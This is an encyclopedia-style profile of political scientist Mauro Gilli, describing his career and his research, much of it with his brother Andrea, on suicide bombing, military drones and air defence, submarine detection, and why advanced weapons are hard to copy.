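# Mauro Gilli: career and research on military technology

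## Who is Mauro Gilli, and where has he studied and worked?

Mauro Gilli is an Italian political scientist who studies how military technology spreads, what armed forces need in order to use it, and why some weapons are much harder to copy than others. His best-known argument is that advanced weapons have become harder to imitate over time, even for a country with China's resources. He developed most of this work, including the main papers, with his twin brother Andrea, who also specializes in military affairs.

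Gilli has been Professor of Military Strategy and Technology at the Hertie School, a university in Berlin for public policy and international affairs, since September 2025. Before that he spent nine years at ETH Zurich, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology. Many biographies still list ETH as his current employer, including Northwestern University's *PhD Placements*, a directory of his old department's graduates, and the Gordon Institute's *Mauro Gilli*, on a Florida International University site. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Dr Mauro Gilli*, a more recent contributor's page, gives the Berlin post and lists him for an event in October 2026.

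Gilli announced his move to the Hertie School on 1 September 2025, and the school's Centre for International Security welcomed him online. A few days later the school described him as a core member of the Centre's research team and thanked the Ax:son Johnson Foundation for supporting the professorship. The school's leadership also credits the foundation with making the post possible in the *Annual Report 2024–2025*. The foundation's *Research and education* page describes it as a private body that exists mainly to promote scholarly research, with applied history as a key theme. The Centre has worked heavily on nuclear security, which fills most of its entry in the annual report, while Gilli mostly studies conventional weapons and the industries that make them.

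### From Turin to Northwestern

Gilli comes from Turin, where he took his first degree, in political science. He then took a master's in international relations and international economics at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), followed by a doctorate in political science at Northwestern University. The Gordon Institute dates the doctorate to 2015, with a major in international relations and a minor in methodology. As a doctoral student, he gave his interests as security studies and international political economy, according to a contributor's note, Fair Observer's *mgilli*. His later work continues this interest in economics by considering how fighter aircraft are made as well as how air forces use them.

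His methodological training is most evident in his work unrelated to war. In 2014 he published three papers on American college athletes with James Druckman, a political scientist then at Northwestern, and two other colleagues. They surveyed the athletes about their views on unions, pay and Title IX, the American law against sex discrimination in education, and about their drug and alcohol use.

The Smith Richardson Foundation, an American funder of policy research, gave him its World Politics and Statecraft Fellowship in 2013 for his doctoral research. Anne Sartori chaired his dissertation committee, whose other members were Jonathan Caverley, Stephen Nelson and Hendrik Spruyt.

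Gilli's later argument already appears on the title page of his dissertation, *The Struggle For Military-Technological Superiority* (Gilli, 2015), whose subtitle lists complexity, systems integration and the "Industrial Challenges of Imitation". In this literature, imitation means building a weapon that matches a foreign one, whether by studying the original from outside, buying an example, taking it apart to learn how to make it (reverse engineering) or stealing the designs. Systems integration means making many advanced components function together in one weapon. The subtitle suggests that copying a complex weapon is an industrial problem, so a state can get hold of the secret and still fail to produce the weapon.

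Four years later, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019), an article in the journal *International Security*, brought that claim to a much wider audience. Harvard's Belfer Center, where Andrea had been a postdoctoral fellow, cites the article with a subtitle that repeats "Military-Technological Superiority", "Systems Integration" and "Challenges of Imitation" almost word for word from the dissertation. The article's title adds China and cyber-espionage. So the general argument came first, and China later became its most prominent case.

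Gilli's keywords in the Northwestern University directory include American power, the balance of power and unipolarity, the condition in which one state is far stronger than any other. These interests may have drawn him to the problem, because a lead of that kind should not last long if rivals can copy American weapons cheaply, but may last for decades if they can't.

### Dartmouth and Zurich

Gilli spent the 2015–16 academic year as a postdoctoral fellow at Dartmouth College's Dickey Center for International Understanding in New Hampshire. In 2016 he moved to ETH Zurich's Center for Security Studies, a research institute for Swiss and international security policy, and stayed until 2025.

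The Center works for policymakers and the public as well as for other academics. After Gilli had left, Raska (2026) summarised one of its web talks in *Caught Between*. The talk was about how drones and AI systems can change within months, while military doctrine and procurement take years. Gilli was the Center's Senior Researcher in Military Technology and International Security. His subjects included military operations and strategy, weapons acquisition, industrial espionage and the culture of organisations that innovate. That is an unusually wide range for a political scientist, and the later papers draw on most of it.

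At some point during his years in Zurich, Gilli was also writing a book. The Gordon Institute gives its provisional title as *Military-Technological Superiority*, with a subtitle about explaining "failure and success" in espionage, reverse engineering and imitation. Gilli lists no book of that name among his publications, and the argument has appeared in journal articles. The 2019 article is mainly about why copying fails, and a full theory would also have to cover when it works.

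### Andrea Gilli and the joint work

Mauro's brother Andrea also began at the University of Turin, but then went to the London School of Economics and to the European University Institute near Florence, where he finished his doctorate in June 2014. The European Defence Agency and the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank, gave his dissertation their 2015 prize for the best thesis on European defence, according to his full CV, *Andrea Gilli*, published by the Italian Ministry of Defence.

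Andrea's thesis was about why European states team up to build some weapons and not others. Technological change was part of the explanation. Governments were more likely to cooperate when a major shift in technology had made their industries less competitive abroad, or when a weapon needed extremely advanced components. Mauro's thesis was about rivals rather than partners, but both theses start from the industry that has to make the weapons.

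Andrea held postdoctoral posts in Prague, at Stanford and at Harvard. While in Prague, he worked as an outside adviser to the board of Leonardo, the Italian defence company. In October 2018 he became a senior researcher at the NATO Defense College in Rome, the alliance's school for officers and officials. He still held that post when he signed the CV in November 2023.

He has since moved to the University of St Andrews in Scotland, almost certainly as a Lecturer, though sources differ on his title. The NATO Defense College Foundation's *Andrea Gilli* lists him as Professor of Strategic Studies, while the NATO Defense College's *Andrea Gilli* and the CDA Institute's *Andrea Gilli* (2025) list him as a Lecturer. The university should be the most reliable source, and the University of St Andrews' *People*, a staff list for its war studies institute, calls him "Dr." while giving full professors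 their title. He is also still a non-resident fellow at the NATO Defense College.

The brothers have published together since 2014. A selected list of Andrea's work from the University of St Andrews includes nine joint articles published between July 2014 and January 2025, often with other co-authors. Two of them, written with colleagues in Italy, are about whether drones have changed air warfare. Others cover how technological change has affected who serves in the American military, and the firepower of guerrilla forces. With three other co-authors, the brothers wrote a 2024 article on hunting submarines in warming oceans. They have continued to work together since. Gilli's social-media account, which already lists his Hertie title, has a pinned article he wrote with Andrea and two others on Europe's need for strategic thinking as well as weapons.

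It's hard to say which brother contributed what. Andrea's name comes first on the articles by just the two of them, but that is also alphabetical order. The Diplomat's 2019 interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, helps a little because the brothers answer separately. Mauro takes the question about Chinese hacking. He grants that having foreign designs is much better than not having them, but he shares the brothers' joint view that the usual account greatly exaggerates how far they help a country produce advanced weapons.

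### A prize, and readers in government

The China article won the brothers the America in the World Consortium's prize for the best research article on American foreign policy and grand strategy. The consortium links the Kissinger Center at SAIS, where Mauro studied, with Duke University and the University of Texas at Austin. Mauro calls it the 2019 prize, but the consortium's *Past Winners* lists it under 2020. Most likely, one date refers to the article and the other to the award.

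The work's influence on governments is harder to establish. Gilli says that officials at the White House's National Security Council, the Pentagon, NATO headquarters and the Italian defence ministry, among other places, have read and discussed his research or asked to know more about it. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the research affected their decisions. The Italian Ministry of Defence published a short CV of Andrea's that quotes an unnamed member of a Pentagon task force on drones as saying, "Your drone article changed our thinking". This is weak evidence, because the quote is anonymous and appears in an author's own CV.

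The evidence of direct contact is firmer, though more of it concerns Andrea. In 2017 he worked on an Asia-Pacific study for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's office for long-range comparisons of military power. The brothers also wrote a policy brief for the NATO Defense College in December 2019. They argued that complexity had made both imitation and innovation in armaments harder, above all for ships and aircraft meant to operate against capable opponents. They wanted the allies to invest more selectively and make better use of members' existing industrial strengths. A defence ministry could act on this advice, but the brief is not evidence that any did.

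### Wanting a weapon, using it and building it

Scholars use "diffusion" to mean the spread of a weapon or method from whoever first had it to others. Diffusion is broader than imitation. An air force that buys and flies foreign drones has taken part in diffusion but not imitation, because it hasn't built a matching drone of its own. The two are easy to confuse in public debate, where a report that a country "has" a new weapon may mean that it bought a few, showed a prototype at an air show or set up a working production line. These are very different achievements, with very different implications for a rival.

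Most of Gilli's research is easier to follow if one separates the questions of who wants a new weapon, who can use it, and who can build it.

The first question is whether a group wants to adopt a method, because it may ignore one that it could easily adopt. It may have no suitable target, or it may have something that works better. The brothers' 2014 article on suicide bombing is largely about such incentives. An observer who forgets them will tend to assume that any group that didn't adopt a method was unable to.

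In their 2016 article on drone warfare, the brothers looked at infrastructure and organisation as well as manufacturing, because a country needs more than the aircraft to use drones. A drone that flies far beyond the horizon needs communications links, people to fly and repair it, and others to interpret its camera footage. A government can buy the aircraft in a single contract, but it may then wait years for the rest.

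Gilli made his name with work on building weapons, the subject of his dissertation and the China article. The ability to build them matters most for states that hope to rival the leading military power, because a state that depends on imports can buy only what others are willing to sell. A terrorist group that wants a simple explosive device doesn't face a comparable problem. Conclusions about stealth aircraft may therefore be wrong for cheap drones or home-made bombs, and the brothers' papers cover all three.

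The answers also affect one another. If a weapon is easy to counter, fewer states have reason to want it, even if it is easy to buy. The later papers on drones and submarines are partly about this, since they cover what a technology achieves once the other side is trying to hide from it or hunt it down.

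## What did his studies of suicide bombing and drones find?

Gilli's first published work on how weapons spread was about suicide bombing, which almost any armed group can afford. In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), Gilli and Gilli asked why some terrorist groups took up suicide bombing while most did not. They reanalysed data that Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, had used to support his explanation. They concluded that the data didn't support it, and that any explanation has to include the incentive to overcome enemies who have better technology.

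### Why some groups adopted suicide bombing

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), holds that an organisation needs money and enough flexibility to change how it works if it is to adopt a military innovation. Suicide bombing is cheap, and Horowitz cites an estimate of $150 for a bomb. But a group has to recruit and train people who will die in the attack, and its experts in older methods may lose standing. He therefore expected older groups, with settled routines, to adopt the tactic less often. Fatah, for example, adopted it well after the younger Hamas.

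To test this, Horowitz studied 233 groups that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. He measured each group's age as the number of years from its founding to 2006. Older groups were less likely to adopt suicide bombing, but the effect was clear only among religious ones. A religious group's predicted chance of adopting it was between 50 and 60 percent in its first five years and 15 percent by year 22. For non-religious groups, the chance was low at every age.

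The brothers accept that organisation can limit the spread of military methods, but they object to how Horowitz measured it. Their most damaging objection is to how he calculated a group's age. His method gives a group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year an age of 23, and one that formed in 2005 and lasted one year an age of 1, though neither had time to build a bureaucracy. The measure therefore reflects how recently a group appeared, and 18 of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing appeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those groups may have adopted the tactic because they were young and flexible, or they may have formed in order to use it, when it was already famous.

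Horowitz replied in January 2015. He defended the founding date as the right measure because his theory predicts that groups founded before the tactic's debut in the early 1980s will find it harder to adopt. He also ran new tests, including one that accounted for each group's last year of activity and dropped groups that had disappeared before 1987. That June, Gilli and Gilli answered in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* that these tests still couldn't separate flexibility from motive. They added that a group active in the 1990s had seen far more suicide attacks to learn from than one that ended in 1987, however flexible either was. The brothers have the better of this exchange. Horowitz's original models controlled for links to Al Qaeda and for groups formed in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, which deals with part of the problem, but neither control measures what a group wanted.

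Their argument about size is weaker. Horowitz borrowed the term "disruptive innovation" from Clayton Christensen, a business scholar who studied why large firms struggle with some new technologies, so the brothers thought size was a better test of flexibility than age. They sorted the groups into four size bands and found that size either made no difference or made adoption more likely. Horowitz replied that they had misunderstood his theory, which drew on a wider literature, and that a band running from 100 to 1,000 members combines very different groups. The brothers then quoted a footnote from his 2010 article, in which he suggested that size may reduce adoption and that nobody had the data to check. But in the main text of the same article, Horowitz wrote that size is less likely to matter for disruptive innovations, so finding no effect of size is weak evidence against him.

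The brothers also objected to Horowitz's assumption that all terrorist groups have reason to consider a new tactic because they face a constant threat of extinction. They saw no grounds for thinking that all 233 groups were equally interested, so he could have mistaken unwilling groups for incapable ones.

They measured motive with an index of how mechanised each group's opponent was, based on the number of tanks and other armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers. They reasoned that ordinary attacks work badly against a well-armoured enemy, so a group facing one has more reason to try suicide attacks. Groups with more mechanised opponents were more likely to adopt the tactic. With the index in the analysis, Horowitz's age measure was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in seven of nine models. Age may still have an effect, but in those seven models the data can't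 rule out chance.

Horowitz objected that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as bases and police stations, which have little to do with tanks, and that the index stops in 2001. The brothers thought it unlikely that a country would armour its patrols and leave its buildings exposed, though they had no data on how well countries protect buildings. By their count, 64.5 percent of suicide attacks were against security targets and 12.2 percent were against political ones, and they treated both kinds of target as well protected. This overstates the protection, since some police stations and government offices are lightly guarded.

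They also argued that a crude index should make the effect look smaller than it is. This holds if the errors are random, but not if the index also picks up some other feature of heavily armed countries. The effect remained when the brothers accounted for wealth and type of government. They also ran the analysis with figures from 1981, before the first attacks in the data, so that suicide bombing could not have caused the mechanisation.

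Their case studies covered Hezbollah, the Tamil Tigers, Chechen rebels and the Provisional IRA. These groups adopted, dropped and returned to suicide attacks as the balance of forces changed, and kept using ordinary methods against unprotected targets. Horowitz doesn't count the Provisional IRA as an adopter, because it forced outsiders to drive its car bombs by threatening their families.

So the brothers did more to weaken Horowitz's evidence than to establish their own explanation, which depends on an indirect measure of motive. In 2025 they published another article on weaker forces, about the firepower of guerrillas.

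### What a country needs to use drones

In their answer to Horowitz, the brothers pointed to their work on drones as a case where organisation does hold back the spread of a weapon. Gilli and Gilli's *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) challenges the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily in a globalised economy. Many scholars and officials feared that drones would soon be everywhere and make wars more likely. The brothers thought most countries would struggle to build good drones and then to use them.

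The industrial limit is the difficulty of designing and manufacturing the aircraft. Even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt the three types studied: surveillance drones, autonomous combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then crash into it.

Infrastructure is a limit because large drones depend on it in flight. In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, an extract from the article, Gilli and Gilli mention armed forces that cannot operate at once more than two Global Hawks, which are large American surveillance drones. Such a force would gain little from buying a third. The organisational limit is experience, because drone strikes require a force to coordinate many advanced systems, which it learns to do only with practice.

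The brothers also thought that drones were easy to stop. In *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016), they wrote that the drones of the time were largely vulnerable even to rifle shots and off-the-shelf software. They argued that simple countermeasures would still work even if more than 80 countries had advanced drones and the organisation to use them. They concluded that the spread of drones was unlikely to have any sustained effect on international stability, even in the short term.

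Three years later Gilli thought events had proved them right. He told Franz-Stefan Gady, who interviewed the brothers about China, that the predictions of 2012 to 2016 now looked "surreal" and that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away". He said that the current generation of drones was vulnerable to basic countermeasures, that reliable drones were harder to develop than most people acknowledged, and that most countries lacked the communications to use them in military operations.

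The debate resumed almost immediately. Between April and November that year, observers recorded more than 1,040 drone strikes in Libya, and the head of the UN mission there spoke of "the largest drone war in the world".

### Testing the drone revolution

Both of those Libyan figures appear in a later article, *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), which Gilli wrote with Antonio Calcara, then a researcher at the University of Antwerp, and other colleagues. They examined Libya and two other wars that many commentators had treated as proof of a revolution.

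The article also corrects earlier sceptical work, including the brothers' 2016 paper. Sceptics had asserted that drones were vulnerable to modern air defences without investigating the claim. They had also judged drones in isolation, although armies use them alongside artillery, jammers and ground troops. Drones had since succeeded in conventional wars where some sceptics expected them to fail.

Those who believed in a drone revolution claimed that drones favour the attacker, because air defences struggle to detect them. They also claimed that drones help weaker states and groups, because they are cheap and simple, and make close combat unnecessary, because they can strike precisely from far away.

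Calcara and colleagues tested these claims against what they call the hider-finder competition, in which each side tries to detect the other and avoid being detected. They date its modern form in the air to the 1960s, when better sensors and guided missiles made it likely that a force could destroy whatever it found. An aircraft has little to hide behind and stands out on radar against an empty sky. But a radar has to send out signals to find anything, and those signals reveal where it is. So the attacker uses decoys to get the defender to switch on its radars, then jams or destroys the radars. The defender moves its launchers, avoids sending signals and sets up false targets. On this view, whether drones succeed depends on which side is better at hiding and finding overall.

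#### Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh

In Libya, the UN-recognised Government of National Accord in Tripoli fought the Libyan National Army of Khalifa Haftar. The Tripoli government received twelve Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones between May and July 2019. Haftar's side, which had Russian-made air defences, destroyed nearly all of them within months. In November Turkey sent surface-to-air missiles and a jamming system called KORAL. The jamming kept Haftar's air defences from detecting the government's drones, and the government resumed flying them.

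This fits the theory well, but the article's figure for drone losses complicates it. The Tripoli government lost 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020. According to a count cited in the article, at most six of those losses came in 2019 and sixteen in the first half of 2020, when the government was winning. Heavy losses therefore don't reliably show that drones have failed. A force may accept them if the aircraft are cheap enough and destroy enough targets before they are lost.

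In Syria, Russian air defences disabled more than 150 drones from 2018 to 2020. Turkey still used drones very effectively against the Syrian army around Idlib in early 2020, but the drones had a great deal of support. Turkish forces found Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, jammed the radars, used some drones to relay data to others, and passed targets to artillery. When the Syrians switched from mobile phones to paper messages, Turkey abruptly lost much of its advantage.

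The 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in 44 days, is the hardest case for the sceptics. Azerbaijan destroyed around sixty air defence systems in the opening phase, while Armenian forces shot down only two of its TB2 drones. Calcara and colleagues attribute this to old Armenian equipment, poor training and Azerbaijan's use of decoys. Azerbaijan converted Soviet-era An-2 light aircraft to fly by remote control. Armenian radars revealed their own positions when they tracked these aircraft, and Azerbaijan then destroyed the radars with missiles and loitering munitions. Drones did less well once Armenia fielded better systems, but these were too few and arrived too late to change the result.

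Drones did not replace close combat in any of the three wars. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to attack the city of Shusha, and fog kept the drones out of the battle. Drones also did not mainly help the weaker side. Azerbaijan spent $2.2 billion on defence in 2020, compared with Armenia's $638 million, and had Turkish support.

The 2022 article makes a convincing case that drones don't win wars alone. Still, Turkey and Azerbaijan used fairly cheap drones to do work that once needed a much stronger air force, though they also needed jammers and decoys. *The drone revolution?*, a later academic article, criticises the wider debate for splitting into believers and sceptics, with little room in between. The 2022 article does take a position between the two, calling drones a significant "force multiplier" when an army combines them with other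 systems. Its authors also warn that the evidence, much of it from news reports on recent wars, is not definitive.

The importance of skilled operators connects this work with another 2022 article. In it, the brothers and two economists found that American recruits came from families about as well off as other Americans, or slightly better off. They linked this to the military's growing need for skilled people.

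#### Can radar see a drone?

The other drone article of 2022, *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* by Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, used radar engineering to check whether drones are really hard to detect. The title plays on the British politician Stanley Baldwin's 1932 warning that "the bomber will always get through".

A drone's small size helps it avoid radar less than one might think, because the distance at which a radar can detect an object depends on the fourth root of how strongly the object reflects its signal. A radar can still detect a drone that reflects one-sixteenth as much as a larger aircraft at half the distance. Flying slowly can help a drone avoid detection, because operators usually set radars to ignore slow objects such as birds, but they can change the settings. Flying low hides a drone behind the curve of the earth, but the defender can put radars on masts, mountains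 or aircraft.

Calcara and colleagues concluded that current drones have no general advantage over a modern, integrated air defence network. Many countries don't have such a network, so the finding applies less to wars between weaker states. The researchers were more cautious about future drones. They pointed out that forecasters tend to imagine better drones facing today's defences, even though sensors and data processing are improving too.

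Both articles are about large drones (maximum take-off weight above 600 kilograms). The radar study left out the smallest drones because their short range and light payload limit them to tactical effects at most. Leaving them out was reasonable in 2022, but it matters a great deal for what followed.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has borne out what Gilli and his co-authors wrote about large drones. Ukraine's TB2s hit Russian columns in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, while Russian air defences were badly organised, but carried out far fewer strikes once those defences were working. An article about Ukraine in Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, presented the hider-finder argument and quoted a Ukrainian pilot who gave the Gray Eagle, a large American drone, a 90 percent chance of being shot down. In *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition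 in air warfare* (2023), Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues, again including both Gillis, maintained that drones like the TB2 are an evolution in warfare and do not favour the attacker.

But most of the drones in Ukraine are much smaller. Soldiers on both sides use cheap quadcopters to watch the front, and steer explosive drones into vehicles and trenches through a video headset. Gilli's three points from 2019 do not apply well to these drones. A jammer or a shotgun can stop one, but an army that has thousands can tolerate losing most of them. Workshops can build many of them fairly easily from commercial parts. They don't need a runway or satellite links, and a small unit can supply its own communications.

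In a report on the war, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that small drones spread quickly because so much of their technology is commercial, and that each side soon copied the other's improvements (CNAS, 2024). This goes against the brothers' 2016 view that drones would spread slowly. CNAS also found that drones had given neither side a decisive edge, partly because both had them. Gilli and his co-authors were right to doubt that drones would overturn the balance of power, but for small drones the reason is nearly the opposite of the one the brothers gave.

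The report also gives some support to their industrial argument. Ukraine tried to match Russia's military drones in number and quality but could not fully close the gap, because those drones use specialised military technology. The brothers had predicted this difficulty, though they had also doubted that commercial drones would spread as they did in this war.

Long-range attack drones fit neither group neatly. Russia has launched thousands of Iranian-designed Shaheds at Ukrainian cities and power stations. A Shahed weighs about 200 kilograms, well under the limit in the 2022 articles, but it can fly more than 1,000 kilometres, so the range argument for leaving out small drones does not apply. The hider-finder argument is still useful, since radars can detect Shaheds and Ukraine shoots many down. But it is mainly about whether a drone gets through, and a defender must also consider cost. An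 attacker may gain even when a drone is stopped, if stopping it uses up a scarce and expensive missile.

Adoption-capacity theory, which the brothers had criticised in their work on suicide bombing, has been fairly accurate about drones. In 2014, Kreuzer used it to predict that advanced strategic drones would spread to few countries, while tactical drones would spread widely and add to existing ways of fighting. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare*, a ten-year review with almost the same title as the brothers' article, he judges that this has largely come true, including in Ukraine. Kreuzer is assessing his own predictions, but his distinction between the two kinds of drone fits the war in Ukraine better than the brothers' broad forecast of 2016.

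### Hunting submarines in warmer seas

The hider-finder idea came from submarine warfare, and Calcara and colleagues credit Owen Cote's account of how the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines during the Cold War. The brothers' 2024 article returned to submarines, which navies find largely by sound. Sound travels differently as water warms, so the team combined climate models with simulations of underwater sound. They estimated that by the end of the century a navy would have to be closer to a submarine to detect it in much of the North Atlantic and, to a lesser extent, in the western Pacific.

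## Why does he think advanced weapons are hard to copy?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli tried to explain why American weapons still had few rivals almost thirty years after the Cold War. Much of the existing theory predicted otherwise. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron had argued that latecomers have an "advantage of backwardness" because they can catch up cheaply by using what the leaders have already worked out. Scholars of international relations applied this idea to weapons, mostly without testing it.

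It is plausible that copying weapons is easier than inventing them. A state that copies saves on research, avoids the leading state's mistakes and doesn't waste money on designs that prove impossible. It can then spend the savings on improving the weapon. Many writers thought globalisation had made copying easier still, because weapons now contain so much commercial technology and hackers can steal designs from abroad. Keith Alexander, a former director of the US National Security Agency, feared that cyber-espionage could cause "the greatest transfer of wealth in history".

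The brothers ask why any state would pay to innovate if copying were so easy. They also cite business research that found that very advanced companies sometimes fail to reproduce an innovation even when they have the original blueprints.

In their own theory, copying a weapon is worthwhile only if the imitator can easily acquire the factories, laboratories and skills it needs, and the leader's know-how spreads before the weapon is out of date. Both conditions held for the great powers around 1900. The brothers argue that weapons have since become so complex that neither holds today.

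### How complexity has grown

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Software has grown even faster. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 had 1.7 million in 2006, and the F-35 had 5.6 million in 2015. Gilli and Gilli (2019) add, in a shorter version of the argument in *Military Technology*, that the American aerospace industry reported 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code in 2000. At that rate the F-35 would have about 33,000 defects, and fixing one can cause another.

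The number of parts matters less than the number of ways they can interfere with each other. If any two parts might be incompatible, a machine with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to consider (this illustration is not the brothers'). Going from 300 parts to 300,000, a thousandfold increase, raises the number of pairs about a millionfold, from 44,850 to about 45 billion.

The number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of parts. The brothers usually write that the problems grow "exponentially", which would be much faster, because each new part would multiply the number of problems. Most pairs never cause trouble, since engineers divide machines into modules to keep parts from affecting one another. The brothers reply that the subsystems of a jet fighter are too closely integrated to separate in this way. For their argument to work, the problems only have to grow faster than the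 parts, which seems likely.

Small flaws in individual parts have also become more damaging. In a turbofan, the type of jet engine that modern fighters use, an error of a tenth of a millimetre can stop a rotating part from working properly with the parts around it. Three loose screws sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch (about three millimetres) can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Weapons also operate in harsher conditions than they used to. The SR-71, an American aircraft that flew at three times the speed of sound, became hotter than 600°F (about 315°C) in flight, so its manufacturer, Lockheed, had to develop new fuels, sealants, paints and wiring.

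All this makes systems integration harder, even when the components are easy to buy. The brothers' best example is Aegis, a missile-defence system that the US Navy first fielded in 1983. More than 75 percent of its components use technology that also has civilian uses. Yet the brothers still called Aegis unrivalled in 2019, and European countries had needed two decades to field a similar system.

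### The means to use a design

An imitator with a complete set of designs still needs absorptive capacity: the laboratories, factories, skilled people and accumulated knowledge to use foreign know-how. In the early twentieth century, an industrial country already had much of this in its civilian economy. The skills for making bicycles and sewing machines helped in making cars, and carmakers could then move into weapons. Within a year of starting to make aircraft engines, Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable one.

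Civilian industry helps much less today. A maker of stealth aircraft needs radar test ranges, supersonic wind tunnels and expertise in special coatings, none of which a car factory has. Shipyard workers take six to eight years to get within 10 percent of their peak productivity. The hardest jobs in submarine design require a doctorate and at least ten years of experience.

The brothers use Soviet submarines as an example. The US Navy had developed propellers that made its submarines much quieter, and a spy ring led by John Walker told the Soviet Union how to manufacture them. But the Soviet Union couldn't use this information, because production required computer-controlled milling machines that were more accurate than any it could make.

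The Soviet Union then bought the machines. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, gives a slightly different account of the espionage, in which Walker's ring revealed that propeller noise was giving Soviet submarines away, so the Soviets sought Western tools to make quieter propellers. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four giant milling machines in 1981 and another four in 1983, for about $28 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied computer controls and software. Both companies evaded Western export controls by describing the goods as less advanced than they were. Specialists installed the computers in Leningrad under a five-year service agreement.

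The propellers support the brothers' point that a secret is of little use without the means to apply it, but they also show that a country can sometimes buy those means. How much the machines helped is unclear. Some people alleged that they made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter, and estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. A propeller is also only one component. An imitator that wants a whole submarine or fighter needs many more capabilities that it lacks, and may not find a seller for each.

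### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The brothers' other condition concerns know-how. The obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people gain by experience and cannot fully write down. The brothers quote Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". An engineer with thirty years in manufacturing, for example, may see at once that one design will be easier to build than another, yet be unable to explain why. Developing a modern weapon produces a great deal of tacit knowledge, because teams spend years repeatedly testing and adjusting it.

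In the interview with Gady, Mauro said that stolen designs may be out of date, leave out how to produce certain materials, or include instructions that make no sense to an outsider. Small errors can then be disastrous. Mauro's examples include a slight change in the chemistry of a rubber seal and a perfect component that corrodes because of the part next to it.

Even the original maker can lose such knowledge, as the United States did with Fogbank, a secret material in its W76 nuclear warhead. It made Fogbank in the 1980s and later closed the plant. When it decided in 2000 to make more, it had few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Nuclear Weapons* (2009). The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, drawing on a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal, says staff rebuilt the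 process from historical records, but the new Fogbank was too pure. The old material had contained an impurity that turned out to be essential, and the records had evidently not made this clear.

The Fogbank case is an excellent example of tacit knowledge, but the brothers' account of it needs some correction. They write that the Navy failed repeatedly to reproduce Fogbank and succeeded only after ten years and more than $90 million. In fact, the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, was responsible for making the material, and the Navy was the customer. The Government Accountability Office put the cost overrun at $69 million, of which only $22 million was spent on solving the production problems. The rest paid for developing a substitute and keeping a warhead assembly plant ready.

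GAO also blamed the agency's poor management. The agency opened its new plant a year late, made too little use of a small pilot plant, and put off work on a substitute until 2007. Lost knowledge therefore explains only part of the delay. The agency eventually made Fogbank again and described it as at least as good as the old material, in a statement reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

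Much of the knowledge behind a weapon is also held by organisations, because no single person can master it all. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. A rival that recruited or kidnapped one engineer would get only a fraction of what it needed. Even Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, Lockheed's most celebrated designer, thought the F-117 would never fly because its shape was so unaerodynamic. It flew because software constantly adjusted the controls, and that software built on more than twenty years of work by dozens of other people.

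The brothers argue that computers can't make up for missing experience. They cite the F/A-18 Hornet, an American fighter with an aerodynamic problem that computer-aided design failed to predict and did little to solve. Its engineers had to rely on extensive testing and their own experience. Andrea similarly told Gady that 3D printing can produce some parts but not a complete engine or radar, and does nothing to make the parts compatible.

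Help from a more experienced country doesn't remove the problem either. Spain worked extensively with France on submarines before developing its own, the S-80. When the project was almost complete, Spanish engineers discovered that a weight imbalance would prevent the submarine from resurfacing. They had to lengthen the hull, and Spain had to enlarge its docks to do the work.

The brothers' example of Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, is less convincing. They write that the Soviet Union obtained Concorde's designs in the 1970s and still produced an inferior copy, the Tu-144. But the Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde, so the original version can't have been copied from designs obtained in the 1970s.

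### Germany's battleships and China's stealth fighter

The brothers tested their theory on Imperial Germany, which copied a British battleship, and China, which tried to match an American fighter. They chose China because it should have found copying much easier than Germany did if, as the opposing view holds, globalisation and espionage make copying easier. China's economy grew by 3,092 percent between 1991 and 2017, while Germany's grew by 88 percent between 1890 and 1916. China also attracted far more foreign investment and, the brothers say, used cyber-espionage more than any other country. If copying was still hard for China, it should be harder for states with fewer advantages.

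Germany sought to match HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain commissioned in 1906. Its turbines and many long-range heavy guns made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade. The navy's leader, Alfred von Tirpitz, opposed more capable ships because their cost might break up the political coalition that supported his plans. He even obstructed German research on turbines. The navy knew of the idea for an all-big-gun battleship from 1903, but its yards kept developing obsolete designs until late 1905.

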